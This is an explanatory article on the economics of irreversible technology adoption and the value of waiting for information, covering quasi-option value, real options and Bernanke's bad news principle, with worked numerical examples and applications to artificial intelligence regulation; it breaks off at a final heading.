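# Irreversible technology adoption and the value of waiting for information

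## The argument and where it came from

Adoption of a technology is irreversible when nobody can undo it later, or when undoing it would cost more than anyone would pay. Since 1974 economists have studied how this irreversibility should affect when to adopt. They argue that if information about a technology's harms is coming, a decision-maker who adopts today gives up the chance to decide later with that information. Economists call this chance the option to wait. It has value, so losing it counts against adopting now and can be a reason to adopt slowly, or later, even where present evidence favours adoption. Economists first applied the argument to forests and wild land, then to genetically modified crops, greenhouse gases and, from 2023, artificial intelligence.

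The same reasoning can apply to a household decision. A woman wants to fell an old tree that darkens her kitchen. Next month a surveyor will find out whether its roots hold up the bank behind the house. She thinks they probably do not, and on balance felling looks like a good idea. It is still sensible to wait, because another month of poor light is a minor inconvenience and she cannot put the tree back if the bank turns out to need it. If she were only moving a garden bench, the survey would give her no reason to delay, since she could move the bench back.

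*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives an example from artificial intelligence. Once secondary schools use large language models (programs such as ChatGPT that generate text), it may be impossible to roll back that use, even after it becomes clear that the programs harm students' learning. The example motivates an assumption in the paper's model and is not a finding about schools, but such use could become hard to reverse if teachers rewrite their courses around the tool and pupils stop practising what it does for them. An education ministry that expects the programs to help on balance, and that will see the results of a careful trial in two years, faces the same problem as in the tree example, on a larger scale.

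### The four premises

The argument needs four things to be true:

- Premise 1: The consequences of adoption are uncertain.
- Premise 2: Adoption is hard to undo.
- Premise 3: Information about the consequences will arrive.
- Premise 4: The decision can still respond to that information when it arrives.

Textbooks tend to list three conditions for waiting to have value. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual of cost-benefit analysis, lists uncertainty, irreversibility, and "waiting and learning", which it treats as one condition. It seems better to split the last one in two, since information can arrive and still be useless.

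If any of the four is false, the reason to wait disappears. Someone who already knows what the roots are doing, for example, has nothing to learn by waiting. The bench illustrates a choice that is easy to reverse, but most real cases fall somewhere between the bench and the tree. The word "irreversible" is also less precise than it seems. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction.

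The premise about information fails where further research or experience cannot reduce the ignorance, and the OECD chapter states plainly that delay then gains nothing. Anyone who calls for waiting therefore needs to explain where the new information will come from. The premise about response can fail in two ways. The information may arrive when nobody can act on it, for instance because a competitor has already released the technology. Or it may be unable to change the decision. If the worst possible finding about a technology is a harm of 8 against a benefit of 10, a sensible decision-maker will adopt the technology whatever the finding, and so has no reason to wait.

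### Expected value, discounting and updating

A few ideas from probability and finance let us calculate this. Suppose that a technology would be used for two equal periods and would bring a benefit of 10 in each, in any unit. There is a probability of 0.3 that it is harmful, in which case it also does 25 of harm in each period. The decision is made by what economists call a planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts all the benefits and harms to society.

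The expected value of an uncertain outcome is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A harmless technology gives 10 per period, and a harmful one gives 10 − 25 = −15. The expected value is therefore 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−15) = 2.5 per period, or 5 over both periods. The planner would average 2.5 per period across many technologies with the same odds, though any single one gives either 10 or −15.

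Discounting accounts for the fact that people generally value a benefit next year less than the same benefit today. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a benefit of 10 that arrives in a year is worth 10 / 1.05, or about 9.52, now. Net present value is expected benefits minus expected costs, after discounting later amounts to today. If the two periods in the example began a year apart, the net present value at 5 per cent would be 2.5 + 2.5 / 1.05, or about 4.88. For simplicity, the example leaves out discounting, which makes the net present value 5. A project passes a conventional cost-benefit test if its net present value is positive and higher than that of the alternatives. The technology passes when the only alternative is never adopting it, which yields 0.

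The standard way for a planner to update on news is Bayes's rule, which revises a probability according to how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. Suppose a technology is harmful with probability 0.3. If it is harmful, it has a one-half chance of revealing the harm each year, and if it is harmless, it never gives a false alarm. The probability that the technology is harmless and the first year is quiet is 0.7, and the probability that it is harmful and the first year is quiet is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The probability of harm after a quiet year is therefore 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18. After a second quiet year it is about 0.10. Acemoglu and Lensman use a continuous version of this calculation. They write µ for the probability that the technology will bring a disaster and λ for the rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is coming. As long as nothing happens, µ falls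 at the rate λµ(1 − µ).

On average, this rule leaves the probability of harm unchanged. Before the first year begins, the planner sees a 0.15 chance of an alarm, which would raise that probability to 1, and a 0.85 chance of a quiet year, which would lower it to 0.18. Weighted by those chances, the two probabilities average 0.3, the same as at the start. So the prospect of news cannot make a technology look better or worse today. Any reason it gives the planner to wait must come from what the planner could do with the news.

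### From Paris forests to artificial intelligence

Two papers published in 1974 set out the argument independently. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, considered the development of wild land when nobody yet knows how much future generations will value it in its natural state. They showed that this uncertainty lowers the net benefit of an activity with irreversible effects, and so supports a more conservative policy. The expected gain from being able to act on later information is still known by their term, quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris whose route threatened public forests. A planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its expected value will choose the irreversible option too often. Henry named this the irreversibility effect, and the term now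 stands for the general claim that the prospect of learning makes it optimal to commit less today. Practical cases like the motorway were a sustained interest of his. According to Linnemer (2026), in *Man of Merit*, Henry carried out detailed case studies of environmental decisions through the 1970s while publishing theory in leading journals.

In the 1980s economists took up the same problem for business investment, where a firm that has built a factory often cannot get its money back. Ben Bernanke wrote on irreversibility and the business cycle in 1983. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, cite both Bernanke and a second 1974 paper by Henry, so the investment research was linked to the environmental work early on. Decamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, who study the timing of investment, credit the two 1974 papers with pioneering the literature on irreversible investment.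 The relationship became less clear after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck published their textbook on the subject in 1994. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the textbook's "option value" related to his own earlier concept.

Lawyers and diplomats arrived at something similar by another road. The precautionary principle entered international agreements from the mid-1980s, and its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", the principle runs, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" action against environmental degradation, so long as the action is cost-effective. (Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*,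 print "serious and irreversible". The difference is not trivial, because with "or" a serious threat comes under the principle even if the damage is reversible.)

Rio's warning against postponement is mostly compatible with the economists' case for it, because Rio concerns postponing prevention and the 1974 papers concern postponing irreversible development. Rio doesn't mention learning, however. It rules out one excuse for inaction but leaves open whether the expectation of better science is itself a reason to do more now. Gollier and colleagues made that question precise by imagining two economies that face the same risk, only one of which will receive new scientific information, and asking which should make the greater effort at prevention today. In their model the answer depends on people's attitudes to risk, and it favours precaution only under conditions they call "quite restrictive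 but plausible".

Models of AI adoption date from 2023. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of an economy can switch to a new technology that promises faster growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Optimal adoption in the model is gradual, and the published version (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) describes it, more cautiously than before, as "typically convex", meaning slow at first and faster once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman knew of no earlier work that combined the speed of adoption across sectors with learning about the risk. Charles Jones had also modelled AI in 2023, as a technology that raises growth at a small risk of human extinction, but nobody in his model learns anything over time.

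Later models have mostly disputed where the learning comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman assume learning by waiting, in which information arrives with time, however many sectors use the technology. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), objected that regulators may find out about harms only from real-world use, and that such learning by use generally favours faster adoption. This is a serious challenge because it accepts uncertainty and the value of information and still reverses the advice. Koh and Sanguanmoo, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), added that the laboratories best placed to learn about a technology often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little incentive to report their beliefs honestly. Their *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) then combined learning by waiting and learning by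 use in one model.

### What the argument is often mistaken for

People who dislike risk will turn down a coin toss that pays 110 on heads and costs 100 on tails, although its expected value is +5. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about expected value, accepts it. The case for waiting for information does not depend on disliking risk. The terminology can obscure this, because environmental economists have an older concept, also called "option value", that does arise from risk aversion. It is the gap between the most that people would pay for something in a risky world and the benefit they can expect from it. The OECD chapter distinguishes this from quasi-option value, which exists for risk-averse and risk-neutral people alike. Henry stated his result for risk-neutral decision-makers too, and the household in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is risk-neutral throughout. If no new information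 were coming, a planner who dislikes risk would still hesitate, but a risk-neutral planner whose only reason to delay was to learn more would go ahead.

Wanting time to build safeguards is also a different reason to delay, though the two usually appear together. The woman with the tree might wait a month for the survey, or for a builder to put up a retaining wall. The survey changes what she knows, while the wall changes what will happen when the tree comes down, so it would be worth waiting for even if she already knew everything about the roots. According to the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, delay can be better than acting now only if one expects to make a better-informed decision later or expects the action itself to become more beneficial. Public calls to slow AI tend to combine these two reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman describe those calls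 as resting partly on the hope of more room for "identifying danger areas and crafting appropriate regulations", which involves both learning and building safeguards. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave safeguards out of their main model to isolate the effect of learning.

The argument for waiting is perhaps most often confused with pessimism. If the probability of harm in the two-period example rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected value per period falls to 10 − 0.5 × 25 = −2.5, and the planner should reject the technology on present evidence, without needing a theory of waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote the pessimist Samuel Butler, whose satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) includes a treatise saying it was necessary to "destroy the more advanced of the machines". They disagree with him, writing that "the point is that we simply do not know".

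The argument for waiting is most distinctive when the decision-maker is optimistic. The OECD chapter gives the example of a forest that a government can convert to farmland now or leave standing for one period. The farmland's value is certain, but the forest's may prove high or low, and the government will learn which by waiting one period. Converting the forest after the wait is worth 140 in either case. Leaving it standing throughout is worth 320 if its value proves high and 60 if it proves low, so the government should preserve it if the value is high and convert it if the value is low. On the chapter's figures, immediate conversion has a higher expected value than permanent preservation, so an ordinary cost-benefit study would favour converting now. Waiting has a higher expected value than either, even with no allowance for fear of a bad outcome.

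## How expected news gives waiting a value

Economists usually explain the value of waiting with a two-period model. In the first period, a planner either adopts a technology or holds off. Before the second period, the planner learns for certain whether the technology is harmful. Only a planner who held off can act on this knowledge, because adoption is permanent. The model assumes learning by waiting, which means the news arrives whether or not the planner has adopted.

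### The model step by step

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, write the model for a tract of wild land that a government can develop or preserve, but it fits a technology equally well. Let B₁(1) be the net benefit of adopting in the first period and B₁(0) the net benefit of holding off. The second-period benefits are B₂(1, θ) with the technology and B₂(0, θ) without it, where θ stands for the truth about the technology, which nobody knows at the start. E[ ] means the expected value over everything θ might be, and max{ } means the larger of the amounts inside. The planner's possible positions are then worth:

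- Adopt now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]
- Wait, and learn θ before choosing again: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]
- Wait, and choose again without news: B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The formula for the value of adopting now contains no max, because a planner who has adopted for good has no choices left to make. That value is therefore the same whether or not news is coming.

The two expressions for waiting have the same ingredients in a different order. A planner who expects news works out the best action for each possible truth and then averages the results, a sequence that Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out explicitly. A planner who expects no news has to average first and then pick one action to cover every possible truth. The first procedure can never give a lower figure than the second:

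E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] ≥ max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

Whatever θ turns out to be, the better of the two actions is at least as good as adopting and at least as good as not adopting. The average result of taking the better action for each θ is therefore at least as high as the average result of always adopting or of never adopting, whichever is larger. (This also follows from Jensen's inequality, because max is a convex function.) The first average is strictly higher if there is some chance that the news would make the planner regret the action that looked best on average.

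In an earlier note, *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann complained that cost-benefit analysts tend to replace uncertain quantities with their expected values. An analyst who does this calculates the right side of the inequality when they should calculate the left.

### The running example

The technology in the earlier example has a benefit of 10 per period and a 0.3 probability of doing 25 of harm per period. Adopting it permanently now has an expected value of 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. A planner who waits gets nothing in the first period. In the second, the planner adopts only if the technology turns out to be harmless, which has a probability of 0.7, and then gains 10. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is 2 more than adopting now, even though adopting now has a positive net present value.

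The margin of 2 is the expected loss that waiting avoids minus the expected benefit it gives up. By waiting, the planner gives up the first period's expected net benefit of 2.5. The planner also avoids a 0.3 probability of losing 15 in a second period with a harmful technology, which is an expected loss of 4.5. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, Graham-Tomasi (1985) similarly reads the general formula as a requirement that the early benefits of an irreversible step at least cover the expected loss in cases where the decision-maker would later want to reverse it.

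The result depends on the news being perfect, which is a generous assumption. Suppose instead that, as in the earlier example of updating, the news has a one-half chance of revealing a harm and never gives a false alarm. A planner who waits will adopt unless there is an alarm, and so will sometimes adopt a harmful technology. Waiting is now worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.15 × (−15) = 4.75, slightly less than the 5 from adopting at once. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the chance of detecting the harm exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56. Better news never lowers the value of waiting, as Graham-Tomasi proves for a much wider class of problems in a 1993 survey, also titled *Quasi-Option Value*. But someone who recommends waiting should be able to say roughly how good the news will be, as well as when it will come.

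### Removing one premise at a time

Suppose that adoption is reversible and perfect news still arrives. The planner can adopt now, collect the expected 2.5 in the first period, and withdraw the technology if it proves harmful. That is worth 2.5 + 7 = 9.5, against 7 for waiting, and the first period's benefit accounts for the whole difference. The news is as useful to the planner as before, but it is equally useful after adoption and after waiting, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

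Fisher and Hanemann (1986) treat this point more generally in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*. They calculate the value of later information after each possible first step. The prospect of news favours the step after which that information is worth more. After permanent adoption it is worth nothing, because no choice remains. In the reversible case it is worth 4.5 after either step, so the prospect of news favours neither.

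Fisher and Hanemann apply the argument to water pollution, where failing to act may be the irreversible step. An authority that controls pollution now, and later learns that the lake was in no danger, can allow the discharges to resume. If it leaves the pollution alone and the lake passes a point of no return, controls will come too late. The argument supports early action here because it favours keeping choices open, which often but not always means doing nothing.

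If adoption is permanent again but no news is coming, adopting at once is worth 5. A planner who waits faces the same odds in the second period, adopts then based on the average payoff, and gets 2.5. Waiting only loses a period of expected benefit. The values are the same if news does arrive but the planner must commit to the second-period decision beforehand.

If instead the planner knows that the technology is harmless, adopting now is worth 20 and waiting is worth 10. If the possible harm is 8 instead of 25, it is too small to change the decision, and adopting now is again better, worth 15.2 against 7.6 for waiting. Graham-Tomasi explains in a survey that, in general, the prospect of learning has an effect only if some possible messages are good news and others are bad.

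### Quasi-option value

In the model, Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is the value of waiting with news minus the value of waiting without it. In the running example, it equals 7 − 2.5 = 4.5.

The number can also correct the decision of a planner who ignores the coming news. This planner values adopting now at 5 and waiting at 2.5, and so adopts. A notional tax of 4.5 on adoption lowers its value to 0.5, so the planner waits. The margin in favor of waiting is then 2, the same as in a full calculation. Fisher and Hanemann explained the concept this way in a 1985 note. Economists call such a charge a shadow tax because nobody pays it.

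Quasi-option value is easily confused with the net advantage of waiting over adopting, which in the example is 7 − 5 = 2. According to Fisher and Hanemann, the economist A. Myrick Freeman confused the two in 1984 and concluded that quasi-option value need not be positive. The net advantage of waiting can be negative, but it is a different quantity. Usage still varies. The OECD chapter on quasi-option value uses the term for the gain from waiting over the better of two immediate commitments, developing now or preserving for good, which is also 2 here. A reader who finds an estimate of quasi-option value should therefore check which difference its author calculated.

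Fisher and Hanemann did agree with Freeman that quasi-option value comes out of a properly structured analysis of the decision, and is not a separate benefit that an analyst can estimate and add to a project's accounts. The 7 for waiting already reflects the planner's ability to respond to the news, so adding another 4.5 would count the same advantage twice. The correction belongs only in a calculation that leaves out learning.

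### What Arrow and Fisher, Henry and Hanemann proved

Arrow and Fisher used a two-period model of land development in which benefits change linearly with the area developed. Each hectare therefore adds the same net benefit, so the choice is between developing all of the land and none. They showed that a decision-maker who ignores the possibility of learning either understates the net advantage of preservation or gets it right. In their model, the prospect of news can therefore turn a decision to develop now into a decision to wait, but never the reverse, because it raises the value of waiting and leaves the value of immediate development unchanged.

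Henry's irreversibility effect amounts to the same result, although he used as his benchmark a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their expected values. In the two-period model, that planner makes the same choice as one who expects no news, because both average over the possible outcomes before they choose.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguished quasi-option value from the more familiar value of information. The value of information is the amount by which news improves the planner's expected result when the planner takes whichever first step is best in each case, with news and without it. Quasi-option value is the improvement when the planner waits in both cases. Hanemann proved that the value of information sets a bound on quasi-option value. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), who report an earlier version of his paper in *The Economic Theory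 of Nature Preservation*, make clear that quasi-option value is at least as large as the value of information. Changing the probability of harm in the running example shows how the two can differ.

| Probability of harm | Adopt now | Wait for news | Quasi-option value | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 9 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 7 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
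| 0.5 | −5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a probability of 0.1 or 0.2, the planner should adopt at once whether or not news is coming, so the news is worth nothing. Quasi-option value is still positive, because a planner who had waited for some other reason would benefit from the news. At 0.5, the planner waits in either case, and the value of the news equals the quasi-option value. At 0.3, the planner waits if news is coming and otherwise adopts at once. The planner gains 4.5 from being able to respond to the news but gives up 2.5 by waiting, so the news is worth 2.

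If the planner at 0.3 can get the news only by paying for a study, the study is worth commissioning at any price below 2. Someone who mistook the quasi-option value for the study's worth would be willing to pay more than twice that.

### When adoption can be partial

Few real decisions are all-or-nothing. A ministry can allow a program in a tenth of its schools, and a government can license a crop in one region. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need modification when the decision-maker can choose any level of development between none and full. According to Fisher and Krutilla, once development can be partial, expected news does not always call for less development now, though it does in various special cases.

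They give one such case, in which the land is divided into parcels, each with its own straight-line benefits, and the value of developing one parcel does not depend on what happens to the others. The planner can then apply the all-or-nothing argument to each parcel. Expecting news may lead the planner to hold back some parcels that would otherwise be developed now, but not to develop any extra ones, so the total area developed is smaller or the same. Fisher and Krutilla thought it plausible enough to divide a large or varied area this way, but were less comfortable assuming that the parcels are independent. That assumption looks at least as doubtful for a technology whose usefulness in one place depends on who else has adopted it.

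Graham-Tomasi (1985) proves the result under a different assumption, that each additional unit of development is worth less than the one before. The planner can choose any level of development in the first period and can increase it in the second but never reduce it. Underlying conditions are the same in both periods, and the planner receives perfect news between them. If no news were coming, the planner would choose the level that is best for a single period and keep it. When news is coming, a higher starting level can't help in the second period, because a planner who starts low can always build more, and it hurts if the news shows that less development would be better. The planner therefore starts at the single-period level or lower, and strictly lower if there is some chance the news will show that level to be too high.

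Partial adoption also gives quasi-option value two possible meanings. In the all-or-nothing model, the shadow tax that corrects a planner's decision equals the gain from learning after a decision to wait. When the planner can choose a level of adoption, the tax applies to each additional unit, whereas the gain from learning is a total, and the two are generally not equal. Graham-Tomasi proposed calling the tax a "quasi-option tax" and keeping "quasi-option value" for the gain from learning. By 1993 he had changed his mind, and his survey argues that quasi-option value properly means the tax, because the tax bears more directly on how much to develop now.

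### Why a positive value does not settle the decision

With an all-or-nothing choice, quasi-option value cannot be negative, because a planner who receives news can ignore it and do whatever would have seemed best without it. But quasi-option value measures only what news adds once the planner has decided to wait. It leaves out the benefits the planner gives up while waiting.

In the first two rows of the table, the expected benefit of using the technology in the first period exceeds the quasi-option value. At a 0.2 probability of harm, the benefit is 5 and the quasi-option value is 3, so adopting now is right. In this example, waiting beats permanent adoption whenever the probability of harm is above 0.25, while the net present value of adoption stays positive until the probability reaches 0.4. The value of waiting therefore overturns the recommendation of an ordinary cost-benefit test only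 between those two probabilities. Below 0.25, adopting now is still right, even though harm is uncertain, adoption is permanent and perfect news is certain to arrive. This is consistent with Arrow and Fisher, who wrote, in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann's note quotes against Freeman, that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual.

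There is a tempting shortcut that gives the wrong answer. One might compare the project's net present value directly with its quasi-option value and adopt if the first is larger. In the running example 5 exceeds 4.5, so this test says to adopt now, although waiting is better by 2. The mistake is to treat rejection today as rejection forever. Even without news, a planner who waits could adopt in the second period and expect 2.5. Traeger calls this amount the simple option value, and his rule is to act now only if the net present value exceeds the quasi-option value and the simple option value together. Here the two add up to 7, so the planner should wait. (The option value in the literature on business investment is a further quantity again, which Traeger also relates to these.)

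Quasi-option value depends heavily on the spread of possible outcomes. Suppose the harm is twice as bad, at 50 per period, but half as likely, with a probability of 0.15. The expected harm is still 7.5 per period and adopting now is still worth 5, but waiting is worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, and quasi-option value rises from 4.5 to 6. An analyst who looked only at expected values would see no difference between the two technologies.

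Attempts to estimate option value in real cases have given mixed results. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) considered a wild grass from the mountains of the Mexican state of Jalisco, which plant breeders might use to develop a perennial maize. On partly hypothetical assumptions, including only a one-in-four chance that preserving the site would bring any benefit, they put the expected future benefits of developing the site at $3.111 billion and those of preserving it at $0.763 billion. The option value of preservation was still $0.328 billion. Development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. A conventional study would have left out this margin, which is modest at about a tenth of the expected future benefits of development.

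The OECD chapter found only a handful of empirical estimates. In a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests, Bulte and colleagues concluded that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, a survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa suggested a large effect. It estimated how much less people would pay for an improvement now because committing meant losing a year in which to learn what the improvement was worth to them. The reduction was more than 75 per cent of the average amount they would pay with the chance to wait. This estimate rests on 158 responses and measures how people value a chance to learn when an interviewer describes one, which may differ from what the learning would actually be worth to them.

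## Comparison with a firm's decision to invest

A firm that is thinking of building a factory has much the same problem as the planner. The construction cost is sunk, meaning that the firm cannot recover it. Nobody knows what the factory's output will sell for, but the firm will know more next year. The firm's position resembles holding a call option, which is a right, without an obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Someone who uses the option gives up the choice of whether to buy, just as a firm that builds the factory gives up the choice of whether to invest. Economists therefore call the right to invest later a real option. They have worked out when a firm should use it in far more detail than anyone has for a planner with a new technology, so it is worth asking how much of their theory applies to the planner.

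### The investment trigger

In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel consider a firm that can pay a cost I at any time and receive a project worth V. Here V is the present value of everything the project would earn from then on. The firm knows V today, but V will move up and down unpredictably. (Technically it follows geometric Brownian motion, in which percentage changes have a constant average and a constant spread, and past changes do not help to predict the next one.) An ordinary cost-benefit test would have the firm invest as soon as V exceeds I. The firm does better to hold out for a higher value, V*, known as the trigger:

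V* = [β / (β − 1)] × I

The number β depends on three inputs:

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{ [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² }

The notation follows Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook. The interest rate is r. Forgone income, δ, is the yearly payout the firm loses by waiting, as a share of the finished project's value, V. Volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V, or roughly the size of a typical surprise.

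Suppose interest and forgone income are both 4 per cent and volatility is 20 per cent. Then r − δ is zero, σ² is 0.04, and β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2. The trigger is 2/(2 − 1), or twice the cost. At a volatility of 40 per cent, σ² is 0.16, β falls to about 1.37, and the trigger rises to about 3.7 times the cost. At that volatility, a firm should wait even if the project is worth three times its cost. The simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* likewise show that, for reasonable inputs, a firm should wait until benefits are double the cost.

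The rule comes from a trade-off between a larger profit and an earlier one. Suppose a project costs 100, its value V is 100 today, and β = 2. The firm plans to invest when V first reaches a level C, for a profit of C − 100. A higher C means a larger profit but a longer wait, and V may never reach it. In this model, one unit of money received when V first reaches C is worth (V/C)^β today, where V is today's value. A plan to invest at 150 is worth 50 × (100/150)², or about 22. Investing at 200 is worth 25, and investing at 300 is worth about 22 again. The best choice is 200, which matches the formula.

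If a firm can wait, the opportunity to invest in a project with a net present value of zero is still worth 25 per cent of the project's cost. McDonald and Siegel find the same figure with slightly different inputs. Even if the project's value falls by an average of 5 per cent a year, they find that the opportunity is worth 6.3 per cent of the cost.

The trigger is sensitive to the inputs. With interest at 4 per cent, it is the following multiple of the cost:

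| Volatility | Forgone income 4% | Forgone income 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.3 |

If the firm lost no income by waiting, β would be 1 and it would never invest. A higher interest rate can raise or lower the trigger. At 20 per cent volatility, doubling the interest rate to 8 per cent raises the trigger to 2.8 if forgone income stays at 4 per cent, but lowers it to 1.6 if forgone income also doubles.

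A firm may also wait when it has nothing to learn. If V were certain to grow by 2 per cent a year, with interest at 4 per cent, the firm should again wait until V reaches twice the cost, only because the project is improving. A high trigger therefore does not always mean that information is valuable.

### The bad news principle

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983) describes investors as trading the extra returns from early commitment against the information they gain by waiting. According to what economists call Bernanke's bad news principle, only possible bad news gives a firm a reason to wait. Volatility makes large gains as well as large losses more likely, but the size of the possible gains does not affect the firm's willingness to invest today.

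Bernanke (1980), the working paper behind the article, has a rule that explains why. The firm should invest now if and only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment will soon look like a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. In the running example, with benefit b = 10, harm d = 25 and probability of harm p = 0.3, the two choices are worth:

- Adopt now: (b − pd) + (1 − p)b − p(d − b) = 2.5 + 7 − 4.5 = 5
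- Wait: (1 − p)b = 7

The term (1 − p)b is the second period's expected benefit from the case where the technology proves harmless. The planner collects it whether or not they wait, so it cancels. Waiting is better when p(d − b) exceeds b − pd, which holds here because 4.5 exceeds 2.5.

Now suppose that a harmless technology would bring 100 in the second period instead of 10, and nothing else changes. Adopting now is worth 68 and waiting is worth 70, so waiting is still better by 2. This is an extreme version of Bernanke's point about net present value. He writes that it is easy to construct cases in which a firm should go ahead with a barely profitable project and put off an enormously profitable one.

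Even a very large promised benefit is no reason to adopt a technology early if the benefit would be just as large after waiting. Losses during the wait do count, including the lives of patients who die before a cure arrives.

The cancellation holds only if waiting doesn't reduce the later benefit, and when that benefit is large, even a small reduction can matter a lot. If a planner who waited got 97 in the second period instead of 100, perhaps because users need practice, waiting would be worth 67.9 and adopting now would be slightly better. So anyone who argues for haste because the potential benefit is huge has to show that delay would reduce it, but a small reduction may be enough.

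*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) extends the principle to a firm whose profit can rise or fall by one step each period. The firm compares entering a market now with entering when profit next reaches a higher step. Both plans earn the same from that point on, so those earnings don't affect the choice. The firm should enter now if the profits it would make during the delay exceed what it would save by paying the entry cost later. A regulation that cuts only very high profits therefore makes the project less valuable without changing when the firm enters.

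Higher volatility raises the trigger because it makes the bad outcomes worse. Bernanke shows that worse bad outcomes strengthen the case for waiting even when the good outcomes improve enough to raise the project's average return.

### Two quantities called option value

Environmental economists and real-options theorists both use the term "option value", and for some years it was unclear whether they meant the same thing. Fisher argued in 2000 that they did. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that his proof depended on a faulty inequality, and Fisher conceded the point, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

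Traeger gives the clearest account of the difference. Quasi-option value measures what learning adds once the planner has decided to wait, while the Dixit-Pindyck option value is the net gain from being allowed to postpone the decision when news is coming. It equals the best result available to a planner who may act now or later, minus the best result available to one who must act now or never. In the running example, the planner who may wait gets 7 and the planner who must choose now or never adopts and gets 5, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 2.

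As long as adoption has a positive net present value and waiting is right, Traeger's general equation reduces to:

Dixit-Pindyck value = quasi-option value + simple option value − net present value

Here the sum is 4.5 + 2.5 − 5 = 2, where the 2.5 is what the planner could still expect from adopting later without news. Other probabilities of harm give different combinations:

| Probability of harm | Net present value | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Dixit-Pindyck value |
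|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

At 0.2 the equation would give −2, but the planner does not have to use the right to postpone, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero. At 0.5 the planner would refuse a now-or-never offer, so there is nothing to subtract. A positive Dixit-Pindyck value always means that the planner should wait. Traeger warns that a zero is ambiguous, because a project that no new information could make worthwhile also has a value of zero. When the value is zero, the planner has to look at the sign of the net present value.

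Dixit and Pindyck illustrate their concept with a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will change to either 100 or 300, with equal probability, and stay there permanently. At 10 per cent interest, building now is worth 600 and waiting to see the price is worth 773, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is the difference, 173. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* calculates a quasi-option value of 227, which is the difference between 773 and the 545 a firm would get if it put off building for a year but learned nothing.

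The 227 is also Bernanke's expected mistake, which is the loss from building a factory that the low price would make unprofitable, multiplied by the one-half chance of a low price and discounted by a year. Waiting costs the firm about 55, because it gives up a year's sales of 200 but saves 145 by paying for the factory a year later. Subtracting 55 from 227 gives the 173 gained by waiting, allowing for rounding. If the high price were 500 instead of 300, building now would be worth 1,600 and waiting 1,773, so the gain from waiting would still be 173.

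The finance paper also challenges Hanemann's result that quasi-option value is at least as large as the value of information. It equates the value of information with the Dixit-Pindyck value. For a project that is not yet profitable but probably will be, the Dixit-Pindyck value can be larger than the quasi-option value because it includes the gain from postponing the project. But a planner who receives no news could also postpone it. Hanemann's result holds if the value of information measures only what the news adds for a planner who is free to wait with or without it, so the dispute seems to be about definitions.

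Traeger thinks the Dixit-Pindyck value is the more straightforward decision rule, but that the quasi-option and simple option values together explain more about the trade-off. The finance paper finds quasi-option value of limited use in applied work. Keeping the two values separate is useful for technologies with uncertain harms, because people often disagree about whether useful information will arrive at all. The separate figures show how much the case for waiting depends on this, which a single figure of 2 in favour of waiting would hide.

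### Whether firms actually wait

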